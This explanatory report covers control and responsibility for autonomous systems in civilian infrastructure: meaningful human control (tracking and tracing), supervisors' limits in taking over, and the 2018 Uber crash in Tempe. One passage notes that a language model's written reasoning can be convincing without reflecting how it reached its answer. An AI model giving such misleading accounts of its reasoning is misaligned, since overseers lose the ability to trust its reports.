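# Control and Responsibility for Autonomous Systems in Civilian Critical Infrastructure

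## What are autonomous systems in civilian infrastructure, and what is at issue?

Autonomous systems in civilian infrastructure are computer-controlled systems that select and carry out actions in changing conditions without a person approving each one. They drive taxis, adjust chemical doses at water works and calculate welfare payments. Engineers have automated parts of these services for more than a century, but older equipment mostly gave one response to one condition that an engineer had foreseen. Newer systems handle situations nobody listed in advance, and some follow rules that a computer derived from data. When such a system injures someone or cuts off a family's income, people disagree about who controlled it, who should answer for the harm and who should pay.

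### What counts as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems and services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or government. The US legal definition, adopted in 2001 shortly after the September 11 attacks, covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Officials found this definition hard to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the government's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. A later priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Policy has since shifted somewhat from protecting particular assets to keeping functions such as electricity supply going when some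 assets fail.

The official US list, *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), names 16 sectors, including transportation, energy, water and wastewater, and government services and facilities. The last is narrower than its name suggests. CISA's *Government Services and Facilities Sector* describes mainly buildings, along with the staff who perform essential functions and the cameras and access controls that protect the buildings. It does not list the software that calculates a citizen's benefits.

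European law comes closer to covering such software. The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary for an essential service, and an essential service as one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Its annex lists eleven sectors, including public administration, energy, transport, drinking water and waste water. The public administration entry covers only central government, so a national benefits agency can qualify, but a town's welfare office does not unless its country goes further than the directive requires. The directive also excludes bodies that work mainly in defence, national security or law enforcement. The transport entries include public transport companies and road traffic managers, but not private motorists.

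In the United States, private companies own and run much of this infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal efforts to manage risk often depend on whether those companies are willing to invest in protection and report what goes wrong.

### Fixed automation, choice and learning

An overcurrent relay opens a circuit breaker when the current in a line exceeds a value set by an engineer. Anyone who knows the settings can predict what the relay will do. It acts without anyone's approval, but it does not select among actions, so it is fixed automation and not an autonomous system in the sense used here.

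By contrast, the program that schedules power stations on a grid compares expected demand every few minutes with the available plants, their costs and the limits of the lines, then selects a combination of plants to run. People wrote its goal and constraints, but they did not specify in advance which plants should run in each situation, such as a windy day with two plants out of service. An engineer can still reconstruct why the program selected a particular combination, because people wrote every rule it follows.

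With machine learning that is no longer so. A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit a body of data, and the rules that result are numerical weights that no person composed. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA issued with eight other agencies from seven countries in all, draws a similar line. (Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.) The agencies put the fixed logic of industrial controllers on one side, and machine learning, large language models and AI agents on the other, because the latter raise harder questions of safety and security. They give several reasons:

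- A learned model can lose accuracy as conditions move away from its training data, for instance after a plant changes its production process. Engineers call this drift.
- Staff may be unable to find out why the model produced a given output, which makes faults harder to diagnose and audits harder to pass.
- Developers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. These models can also produce plausible falsehoods, and the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

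Some products keep learning after installation. In 2026 the software company RLCore presented one for water and wastewater plants. In Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, the company describes it as a layer that works alongside a plant's existing controls and keeps adjusting performance. If an operator tested such a product in January, its rules would be somewhat different by June.

Most AI in industrial plants has a more modest role. In the agencies' survey of established and potential uses, predictive models mainly detect faults, forecast maintenance and make recommendations to staff. A few run inside the controllers, where they help balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models are used mostly in the business offices. Learning and autonomy are separate properties, since a learned model that only recommends a repair is not autonomous, while a program with hand-written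 rules can be.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases is a control loop, in which a system measures something, selects a response, acts, and measures again. When a person is in the loop, the system does not act until that person approves the action. A person on the loop watches the system act and can veto or override it. When people are out of the loop, they take no part while the system acts.

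At a waterworks, the same dosing software could run in three ways. It might propose a dose and wait for a technician to confirm it, set the dose itself while the technician watches a screen, or run overnight with the control room empty.

The best-known definitions come from a debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to make a difference, a qualification that matters well outside warfare. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, applies the terms to automated processes in general, with "in" meaning direct involvement, "on" meaning oversight and "out" meaning absence.

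*Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, points out that many people who use terms such as "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean. An official who signs off the formula for a benefit each year is in that yearly loop, but out of the loop in which software applies the formula to a particular claimant. The guide also lists a position after the loop, where people review what the system did once it has finished, and for public services this position is often the one that matters most.

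The labels also don't indicate whether the person can do anything useful from their position. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this as meaningful human control, which is enough control to keep people morally responsible for what a system does.

### The parties

Six parties recur in disputes about these systems. The developer is the organisation that designs and builds the system. The operator is the organisation that runs the service in which the system works, such as a bus company, a water utility or a benefits agency. Engineers often use "operator" for the person at the controls, but this report calls that person the supervisor, who watches the system and is expected to step in. The regulator sets the conditions of use and checks that the others meet them. Users are the people the service is for, such as passengers, households and claimants. Bystanders have no dealings with the service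 but can still be hurt by it.

Real projects have more parties than this. A utility may buy one company's controller, which runs a second company's AI model, and pay a third company to install it. CISA and its partner agencies advise infrastructure companies to agree in advance with all of these suppliers on who does what. The agencies also advise asking where a product contains AI, since some industrial devices now come with it built in, and keeping the ability to turn those features off.

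### Three systems in use or on trial

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. The company that runs them delegates steering, braking and speed to software, which adjusts them many times a second. A passenger can ask the car to pull over, and remote staff can help a stuck car, but neither can undo a manoeuvre that lasted half a second.

In wastewater treatment, engineers are preparing to let machine learning make a slower decision, which is how much disinfectant to add as the water changes. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* announces a Water Research Foundation project to test machine-learning control of chloramination, which is disinfection with compounds of chlorine and ammonia. Too little leaves germs alive, while too much wastes chemicals and can harm life in the river that receives the water. Dosing pumps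 respond within seconds or minutes, and the water then needs time in a tank for the chemicals to work. A supervisor who notices a bad reading therefore has some chance to switch to manual dosing, but cannot recall water that has already left the plant.

Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes, involves the same kind of delegation without physical machinery. Each month, software sets the payment by applying the benefit's rules to the earnings that employers have reported to the tax authority. In routine cases no official approves the amount. Because the software follows written rules, it is close to fixed automation, but it applies them to millions of households whose circumstances change. Claimants who think the amount is wrong can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, but this can take months, during which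 they still have to pay rent.

Live supervision therefore does little about a braking error that lasts half a second, but it is more useful at the treatment plant. With Universal Credit, the person who received the wrong amount usually starts the correction.

### Five senses of responsibility

People who argue about who is responsible for an automated system often mean different things by the word. An invented case separates them.

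Suppose a city bus company runs driverless buses on fixed routes. A developer supplied the driving system. In a control room, one supervisor watches eight buses and can stop any of them with a button. On a wet evening, a bus turning left fails to detect a cyclist beside it, knocks her down and breaks her leg. Investigators find dirt on a side sensor. The bus had reported the fault that morning, and a depot manager had sent it out anyway to keep to the timetable. An alarm reached the supervisor two seconds before the collision.

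The injury had many causes, including the turn, the missed detection, the dirt, the rain, the manager's decision, the alarm that came too late for anyone to act on, and the bus itself. Something can cause harm in this sense without having a mind or being at fault, just as a falling branch can.

Before the bus left the depot, the company had a duty to keep the sensors clean, the developer to test the system in rain and at dusk, the supervisor to watch the screens, and the regulator to check that the service met its conditions. These responsibilities come with a role, and a party can fully meet its duty and someone can still be hurt. CISA and its partners appear to mean this kind of responsibility when they write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". The statement does not specify which humans are responsible, or what any of them would owe to a person with a broken leg.

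Culpability, or deserving blame for a wrong, is narrower because it depends on what someone intended, knew or could control. The depot manager knew about the fault and had the authority to hold the bus back, so blaming the manager seems fair. Blaming the supervisor, who had two seconds and eight screens, seems much less fair, even though the supervisor was the only person with a button that could have stopped the bus. If the sensor had been clean, the company had followed every procedure, and the system had still failed in a way that no test had shown, it may seem that somebody ought to be to blame but nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap and dispute whether such gaps exist.

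The bus company owes an explanation in either version. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, here the cyclist, the regulator and perhaps a court. Even those who did nothing wrong have this duty, because investigators must hear from them before clearing them. Accountability also depends on records. CISA and its partners advise companies to log the decisions of AI systems for later investigation, under an identity separate from those of human users and ordinary machines. Without such a log, the company might be unable to determine whether the system or the supervisor started the turn.

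Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, such as the cyclist's hospital bills and lost wages, and the law can impose it with or without fault. A legislature could make the bus company pay in every case and let it recover the money from the developer if the software was defective. The company's insurer might end up paying the cyclist even though it did not cause the harm or do anything wrong. Compensating her would not determine whether the manager should keep the job.

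### The case for automating, and the worry

The clearest argument for automation is speed. Some power line faults need a response within a fraction of a second, faster than any supervisor can read a screen. A program can also process a million benefit claims in the time an official needs to process a few.

CISA and its partners list cost savings, efficiency and better decisions among the potential benefits of AI for infrastructure companies. To show how a company might weigh a purchase, they describe a hypothetical company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25% and lower maintenance costs by 15%. These figures are illustrative targets rather than measured results.

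The third argument is that software avoids human errors, such as those made by drivers who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones, and by clerks who mistype figures. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts safer transportation among the benefits already visible. But software also makes errors of its own, and it can repeat one across a whole fleet or caseload before anyone notices. Whether a service becomes safer depends on which errors disappear, which new ones appear and how bad each kind is.

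The worry is that people may become less able to step in. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or to reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle to contain. CISA and its partners warn that problems in an AI system with direct control can escalate before staff notice them, and that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

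The usual answer is to keep a person in the loop, but this arrangement can also fail. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways it breaks down, finds that the failures are often outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. The nine agencies also recommend that any process run by AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control needs staff who still practise it, but part of the saving from automation comes from employing fewer of them.

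## When is a system that acts by itself under human control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) credits it to a 2013 publication by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The group held that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Diplomats and scholars adopted the phrase widely. It seemed more precise than talk of a human "in the loop", and it directed attention to the quality of the control. But it gave engineers and legislators little practical guidance, because nobody had worked out in detail what makes control meaningful.

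Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed the account that much of the later work starts from. They began with weapons but meant the account to cover civilian systems too, and took self-driving cars as their first example. Both worked at Delft University of Technology, as did most of the people whose refinements appear below.

### Why presence and a button are not enough

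A person can influence part of a process without influencing the part that matters most morally. They may also lack information or options. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has a causal role but decides nothing. Others have the information but cannot use it, because events move too fast or because they misunderstand what the machine can do. A supervisor who has two seconds to stop a bus as it turns is in the loop in some sense, but has no meaningful control over the turn.

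Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a legal reason. A court can often order compensation from someone who had simple causal control over an event, but criminal guilt usually requires more, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government names a person as responsible for a machine without giving that person real control, the blame may be unfair and prosecutors may struggle to secure a conviction.

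The usual engineering idea of control does not settle whether an autonomous system is under human control. In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels: planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the wheel and pedals. On this approach, a car is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person at one of these levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, object that this standard is too easy to satisfy. A car could count as under human control merely because it heads for the address its passenger chose, even if the passenger has no idea how it drives. Software could also count as a controller, although nobody can hold it morally responsible.

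### Guidance control

Philosophers dispute how much control people need over their ordinary actions to deserve blame or praise for them. Some think that responsibility requires a special human power to act outside the chain of causes. If they are right, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even when biology, upbringing and circumstances explain what they do. In their view, responsibility depends on whether a person can respond rationally to a situation, so someone could still be responsible when a machine carries out part of the action.

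Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory that John Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control" and set two conditions for it.

First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person with strong reasons to act differently would recognise them and act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger through the window and recognise that helping would be right and safe, but be unable to act on that reason because they cannot go outside.

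Second, the process must be the person's own. People make it their own when they see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may blame or praise them for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted a random process and is responsible for the result. Brainwashed people respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's, so the process is not their own.

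Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a process inside one person. The Delft philosophers extend that process to include machines, other people, and the rules and equipment around them. A driverless bus, its control room, traffic law and the company's maintenance routine can all be part of the process through which people act on the road. The two conditions then become tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

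A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick argued that a true and well-supported belief is knowledge only if it also follows the facts. The person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would still hold it if circumstances changed a little but it remained true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does not track the temperature, even when the room happens to be at 20 degrees, because it would show the same reading if the room were colder.

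They illustrate the point with a program from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. The program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it gave good results. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the program was detecting the snow. A husky standing in snow would have come out as a wolf. To track the animals, the program would have to meet two conditions:

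- If the picture showed a wolf, the program would classify it as a wolf, whether the background was snow or grass.
- If the picture showed a husky, the program would not classify it as a wolf, again whatever the background.

Both conditions concern pictures that the program may never have received. A record of correct answers is therefore not enough to establish tracking, because a system can answer correctly by using the wrong feature as long as that feature appears together with the right one.

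To meet this condition, a system must get the facts right and also change its behaviour when the relevant human reasons change. A bus that detects every cyclist but gives them no more room than parked cars fails the second requirement, because its behaviour does not reflect the reason that detecting cyclists matters.

### Tracing

Tracing starts from the problem of drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk at the moment of a crash to respond to any reason. We still hold the driver responsible, because they were sober when they chose to drink and knew they would be driving home. Responsibility traces back to that choice. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to the stranger.

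The drunk driver example involves one person at two times, but an autonomous system involves many people and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea with the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. Before take-off, the pilot should check that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who skips this check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for having skipped it. But no pilot can inspect everything, so pilots must rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed, responsibility may trace to that person instead. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

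The final version of the tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The condition is not met if two people each have only one kind of understanding. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a carmaker that knows the limits of its software but passes responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions, and a driver who accepts responsibility but badly overestimates what the car can do. Neither is well placed to prevent a crash. The condition is partly meant to prevent such accidents by ensuring that someone has both the knowledge and the motive to act before anything goes wrong.

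### A pump controller and an empty reserve

A system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other, as in this invented case. A town's waterworks pumps drinking water to a hilltop tank that feeds the pipes below. The utility reserves the bottom third of the tank for firefighting. A learned controller runs the pumps, and its target is to keep the pressure in the pipes within a certain range at the lowest cost. One summer evening, the controller meets its target by draining the tank far below the reserve line. Around midnight a warehouse catches fire, and the hydrants run dry after twenty minutes.

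Suppose first that the controller had no information about the reserve. The engineer who configured it had tested it for months. She knew that it would drain the tank whenever electricity was expensive and that she was responsible for its settings. She meant to enter a minimum water level but forgot. The controller kept the pressure in range, but tracking fails because it would have drained the tank whether or not the town needed water for fires, much as the classifier gave the same answer for any animal in snow. Tracing holds because the engineer understood what the controller could do and that others could blame her for it.

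Now suppose the controller did have a minimum level, with one exception that the health authority had requested. The controller could use the reserve if nobody had reported a fire and pressure was about to fall so low that dirty groundwater could enter the pipes. That evening a water main burst and the exception applied. The controller responded to the facts and to the priorities people had given it, so tracking holds. But the developer's programmers, who knew about the exception, assumed that the utility was responsible for warning the fire service. The utility's duty manager knew she was responsible for the reserve, but believed the controller could never use it. Tracing fails because nobody understood both what the controller could do and their own responsibility for it.

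Both conditions are necessary, so the controller was not under meaningful human control in either history. To fix the problem in the first, the utility needs to enter the missing limit and test it. Better software would do little in the second, where the manager needs to learn about the exception and agree on a warning procedure with the fire service. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone is responsible for the harm in the second history.

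### Where control can lie

Neither condition gives priority to the supervisor. A system can track the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have an automated car follow the traffic rules set by a public authority rather than each driver's interpretation of them. Similarly, if the law required the firefighting reserve and the controller kept it even though the supervisor wanted to save electricity, the controller would be tracking the legislature's reasons. A button that let the supervisor override the limit would add human involvement but could weaken control in the sense used here.

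More automation can bring more human control, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue from a 2016 crash. A Tesla on Autopilot, its driver assistance system, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. The car responded to his immediate commands and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his wider aim of arriving safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor registered that he was in no position to step in. A car that slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings would have done more by itself and served that aim better.

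Engineers can also improve control without making the machine more capable, by changing its surroundings. A vehicle that cannot safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a separate lane where it never meets them. At the waterworks, the utility could move the outlet for everyday supply higher up the tank, so that the controller could not draw on the reserve.

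A system under human control can still be a bad one. Suppose the utility's directors knew about the fire risk and decided to use up the reserve every summer to save on electricity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for military advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants for the commander's own reasons. The directors would likewise be in control, and they would clearly be culpable.

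### Near and distant reasons

The original account does not establish which reasons should take priority when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking them by how closely they influence what the system does. The nearest reasons are simple and immediate, such as an intention to brake or steer left. Plans, such as driving home, are further away. Laws and social norms are further still, and they usually affect behaviour only by shaping plans and intentions. Only the relative order matters, so a steering command from Earth is still the nearest reason for a Mars rover's turn even if the rover responds about 14 minutes late.

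To show how an engineer might use the ranking, they give an example with two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then imagine two drivers. Lucy turns off the autopilot and drives home through fog. The car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck, then swerves, because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck and tries to drive past it. His car takes over the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because its rules rank the legal duty to rescue, a more distant reason, above his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend building John's car. These rules favour safety and public norms over individual freedom, and the two authors note that other rules could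 reverse the order.

At the waterworks, the two rules would deal with the first history, since a standing policy on the reserve would override an instruction to save electricity tonight. They would not help with the second, because clean drinking water and water for fires are both distant reasons, and the ranking does not show which is more important.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the whole system, including the people in it, has to respond to reasons, and that designers can build this response into ordinary equipment. This is their reply to the common objection that machines cannot recognise reasons, let alone conflicts between them. For example, a float valve that closes at the reserve line makes the waterworks respond to the reason for keeping a reserve, although the valve itself understands nothing.

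### Whose reasons, and which kind

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems should track normative reasons rather than motivating ones. A motivating reason is the one a person acts on, whether or not it is a good one. A normative reason is one that counts in favour of acting. The proposal fits the theory's origins, since the person with agoraphobia has a strong motive for staying indoors but lacks control because they cannot act on the better reason to go out.

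If tracking concerns normative reasons, the utility directors' controller fails the condition, because a lower electricity bill does not justify leaving a town without water for fires. The conclusion that a controlled system can serve bad ends therefore depends on which kind of reason counts. Normative reasons also often apply to everyone. The danger of fire is a reason for the engineer, the manager and the developer alike, so knowing that a controller tracks it does not identify the person in control. On this view, tracing is needed to identify that person.

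Kozlovski doubts that systems should track only good reasons. A car should probably refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, but it is much less clear that it should refuse to take a gambler to a casino with his child's college fund, even though that is a terrible decision. Giving each system an explicit moral operational design domain, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest, is one way to separate such cases. Engineers already define operating limits such as road type and weather, and the moral version adds limits on what the system may do and which considerations it should assess. In Kozlovski's example, it could ban driving on lawns except in emergencies and exclude the passenger's choice of destination from what the car assesses.

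### From theory to design requirements

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, which makes them easier to use in design. Calvert comes closer to a procedure, with nine principles he derived after reviewing work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, as well as related approaches to responsible design. Applied to the invented waterworks, these principles might lead to the following.

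| Principle | What it could mean for the pump controller |
|---|---|
| Separating near from distant control | List who can act on the pumps tonight and who shapes them from further away, such as the developer and the regulator |
| Tracing | Name someone who knows when the controller will use the reserve and accepts responsibility for it |
| Tracking | Make the controller respond to the reserve as well as the pressure, and let people challenge how it performs |
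| Viewing the whole system | Test the tank, sensors and hydrants together with the software |
| Both design and evaluation | Apply the conditions before installation and again once the plant is running |
| Updating | Revise the rules after a near miss, and let supervisors learn from experience |
| Involving those concerned | Consult firefighters and the health authority before setting priorities |
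| Joint human and machine control | Write down what the controller does, what the supervisor does and when one takes over from the other |
| Redundancy | Add a separate low-level alarm that works even if the controller fails |

The redundancy principle was not part of the earlier theory. Most of the other principles identify questions for designers to ask, but each field decides which answers are acceptable. Calvert and his colleagues have gone furthest with tracing, developing a method for automated cars that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture, because designers must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), treats meaningful human control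 as a principle to guide design, not an end-state that a vehicle reaches, and adds that designers need mechanisms for identifying the relevant people.

### Disputed reasons, missing thresholds and opaque models

Critics can object that people disagree about which reasons are relevant, so they will also disagree about whether a system is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Two people can share their definition and still disagree about whether a car is under control, because they disagree about what is owed to other road users. For infrastructure, the problem is often less serious than it sounds, because legislatures and regulators have the authority to settle some of these questions. For example, a utility can obey a rule about firefighting reserves without resolving the ethical questions behind it.

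Kozlovski raises a harder problem. Reasons sometimes do not settle a choice, even when everyone agrees on what they are. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but calling them exactly equal would also be odd, because no common unit measures them. Kozlovski argues that ranking near and distant reasons assumes such a unit. This is only partly fair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a relative order, not a score. But their order cannot resolve a conflict between two distant reasons, such as clean water and firefighting.

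He mentions two possible solutions, which are for designers to define the goal more precisely or for someone to commit to one option and so create a new reason to favour it. He leaves open whether either would work for AI systems. A town council could at least make such a commitment publicly, by deciding that clean water comes first and telling the fire service. People could still dispute the choice, but they would know who had made it.

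No system responds correctly in every possible situation, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient tracking and say that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They say a care robot would need to respond better to signs of distress than a robot in a shop, but they give no method for setting the threshold. Regulators could set one without a philosophical theory, as engineers do with tolerances for bridges and brakes, but they would need to know which situations to test. The classifier's mistake is easy to find once someone thinks to test it on a husky in snow, and much harder to find before then. For now, the tracking condition is more useful for identifying a particular failure than for certifying that a system has none.

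Finally, tracing may require more understanding of learned systems than anyone has. Kozlovski notes that the account leaves open whether a person must understand the system's inner logic or only how it usually behaves. In an example he discusses from Baum and colleagues, a manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited software, unaware that it discriminates against Black women. Because the manager knows that he is rejecting the applicant but not that he is discriminating, Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. They want such software to explain its advice, but explanations can mislead. A second model that explains the first may produce only a plausible story, and Barez and colleagues warned in 2025 that the reasoning steps a language model writes out can be convincing without reflecting how it reached its answer.

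Santoni de Sio later replied that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility. The 2018 definition partly supports him, because it requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects but does not mention its internal workings. The engineer in the first history learned from months of testing, without reading the controller's numerical weights, that it drained the tank when electricity was expensive.

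That answer is good for a stable system working in conditions like those of its tests. It is weaker when conditions change or when a product keeps learning after installation. An operator can then limit the system to conditions it has tested, and repeat the tests as the model changes. If even then nobody in the chain can judge what the system might do, the system fails the tracing condition, however well it has performed so far.

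## Can a human supervisor step in when automation fails?

Many operators rely on a human supervisor to take over when an autonomous system encounters something it cannot handle. This works only if the supervisor notices the problem, understands it and acts in time. Psychologists began testing whether people can do so in the 1940s, after radar crews on British patrol aircraft missed submarines during long watches. Much of the evidence since then is discouraging, but it also shows which arrangements give a supervisor a reasonable chance of stepping in successfully.

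### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in factories and process plants. Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it more reliably than people, yet they leave people the parts they could not automate and ask them to check that the machine is working properly.

Attention fades when little happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They began missing more double steps within the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for much longer than half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

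Skill also decays without practice, so a supervisor who used to run a plant by hand may be less able to do so by the time the automation fails. Handling the failure may take more skill than normal operation did. Some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next.

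More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. It compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in all. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

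The longer a system runs without incident, the more its supervisors trust it and the less closely they watch it. Psychologists call this lack of attention automation complacency. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain. Complacency is not simply laziness, because someone who has checked a machine 5,000 times and found nothing wrong has some reason to expect nothing the next time.

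Finally, the hardest failures often come with the least warning. Bainbridge pointed out that a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a pump controller might keep the pressure steady by running the pumps faster as a leak grows. The supervisor sees a normal reading until the pumps reach their limit, and then has to diagnose an advanced fault without having seen it develop.

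### How long drivers need to resume control

Cars that drive themselves only under certain conditions must sometimes hand control back to the driver. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of these handovers in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). On average, drivers took over in a little under three seconds. They were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or looking at another task.

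People take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when prompted (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). The median response time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 139 metres during a five-second takeover. The slowest driver in that experiment would have travelled more than 700 metres before taking over. Because the slow responses are the dangerous ones, a carmaker cannot plan around the average takeover time.

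Drivers may also steer poorly at first after taking back the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. All these drivers received a signal to take over, and someone who has to notice the failure unaided may need longer.

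### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, so it was both developer and operator. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

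The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
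| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round; the software suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

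Two design choices explain most of these errors. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its supervisors to expect such pedestrians, and the supervisors told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

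The car did not brake hard because Uber had worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required hard or abrupt braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the supervisor time to act, but it did not alert the supervisor that the delay had begun. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

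The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the test software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

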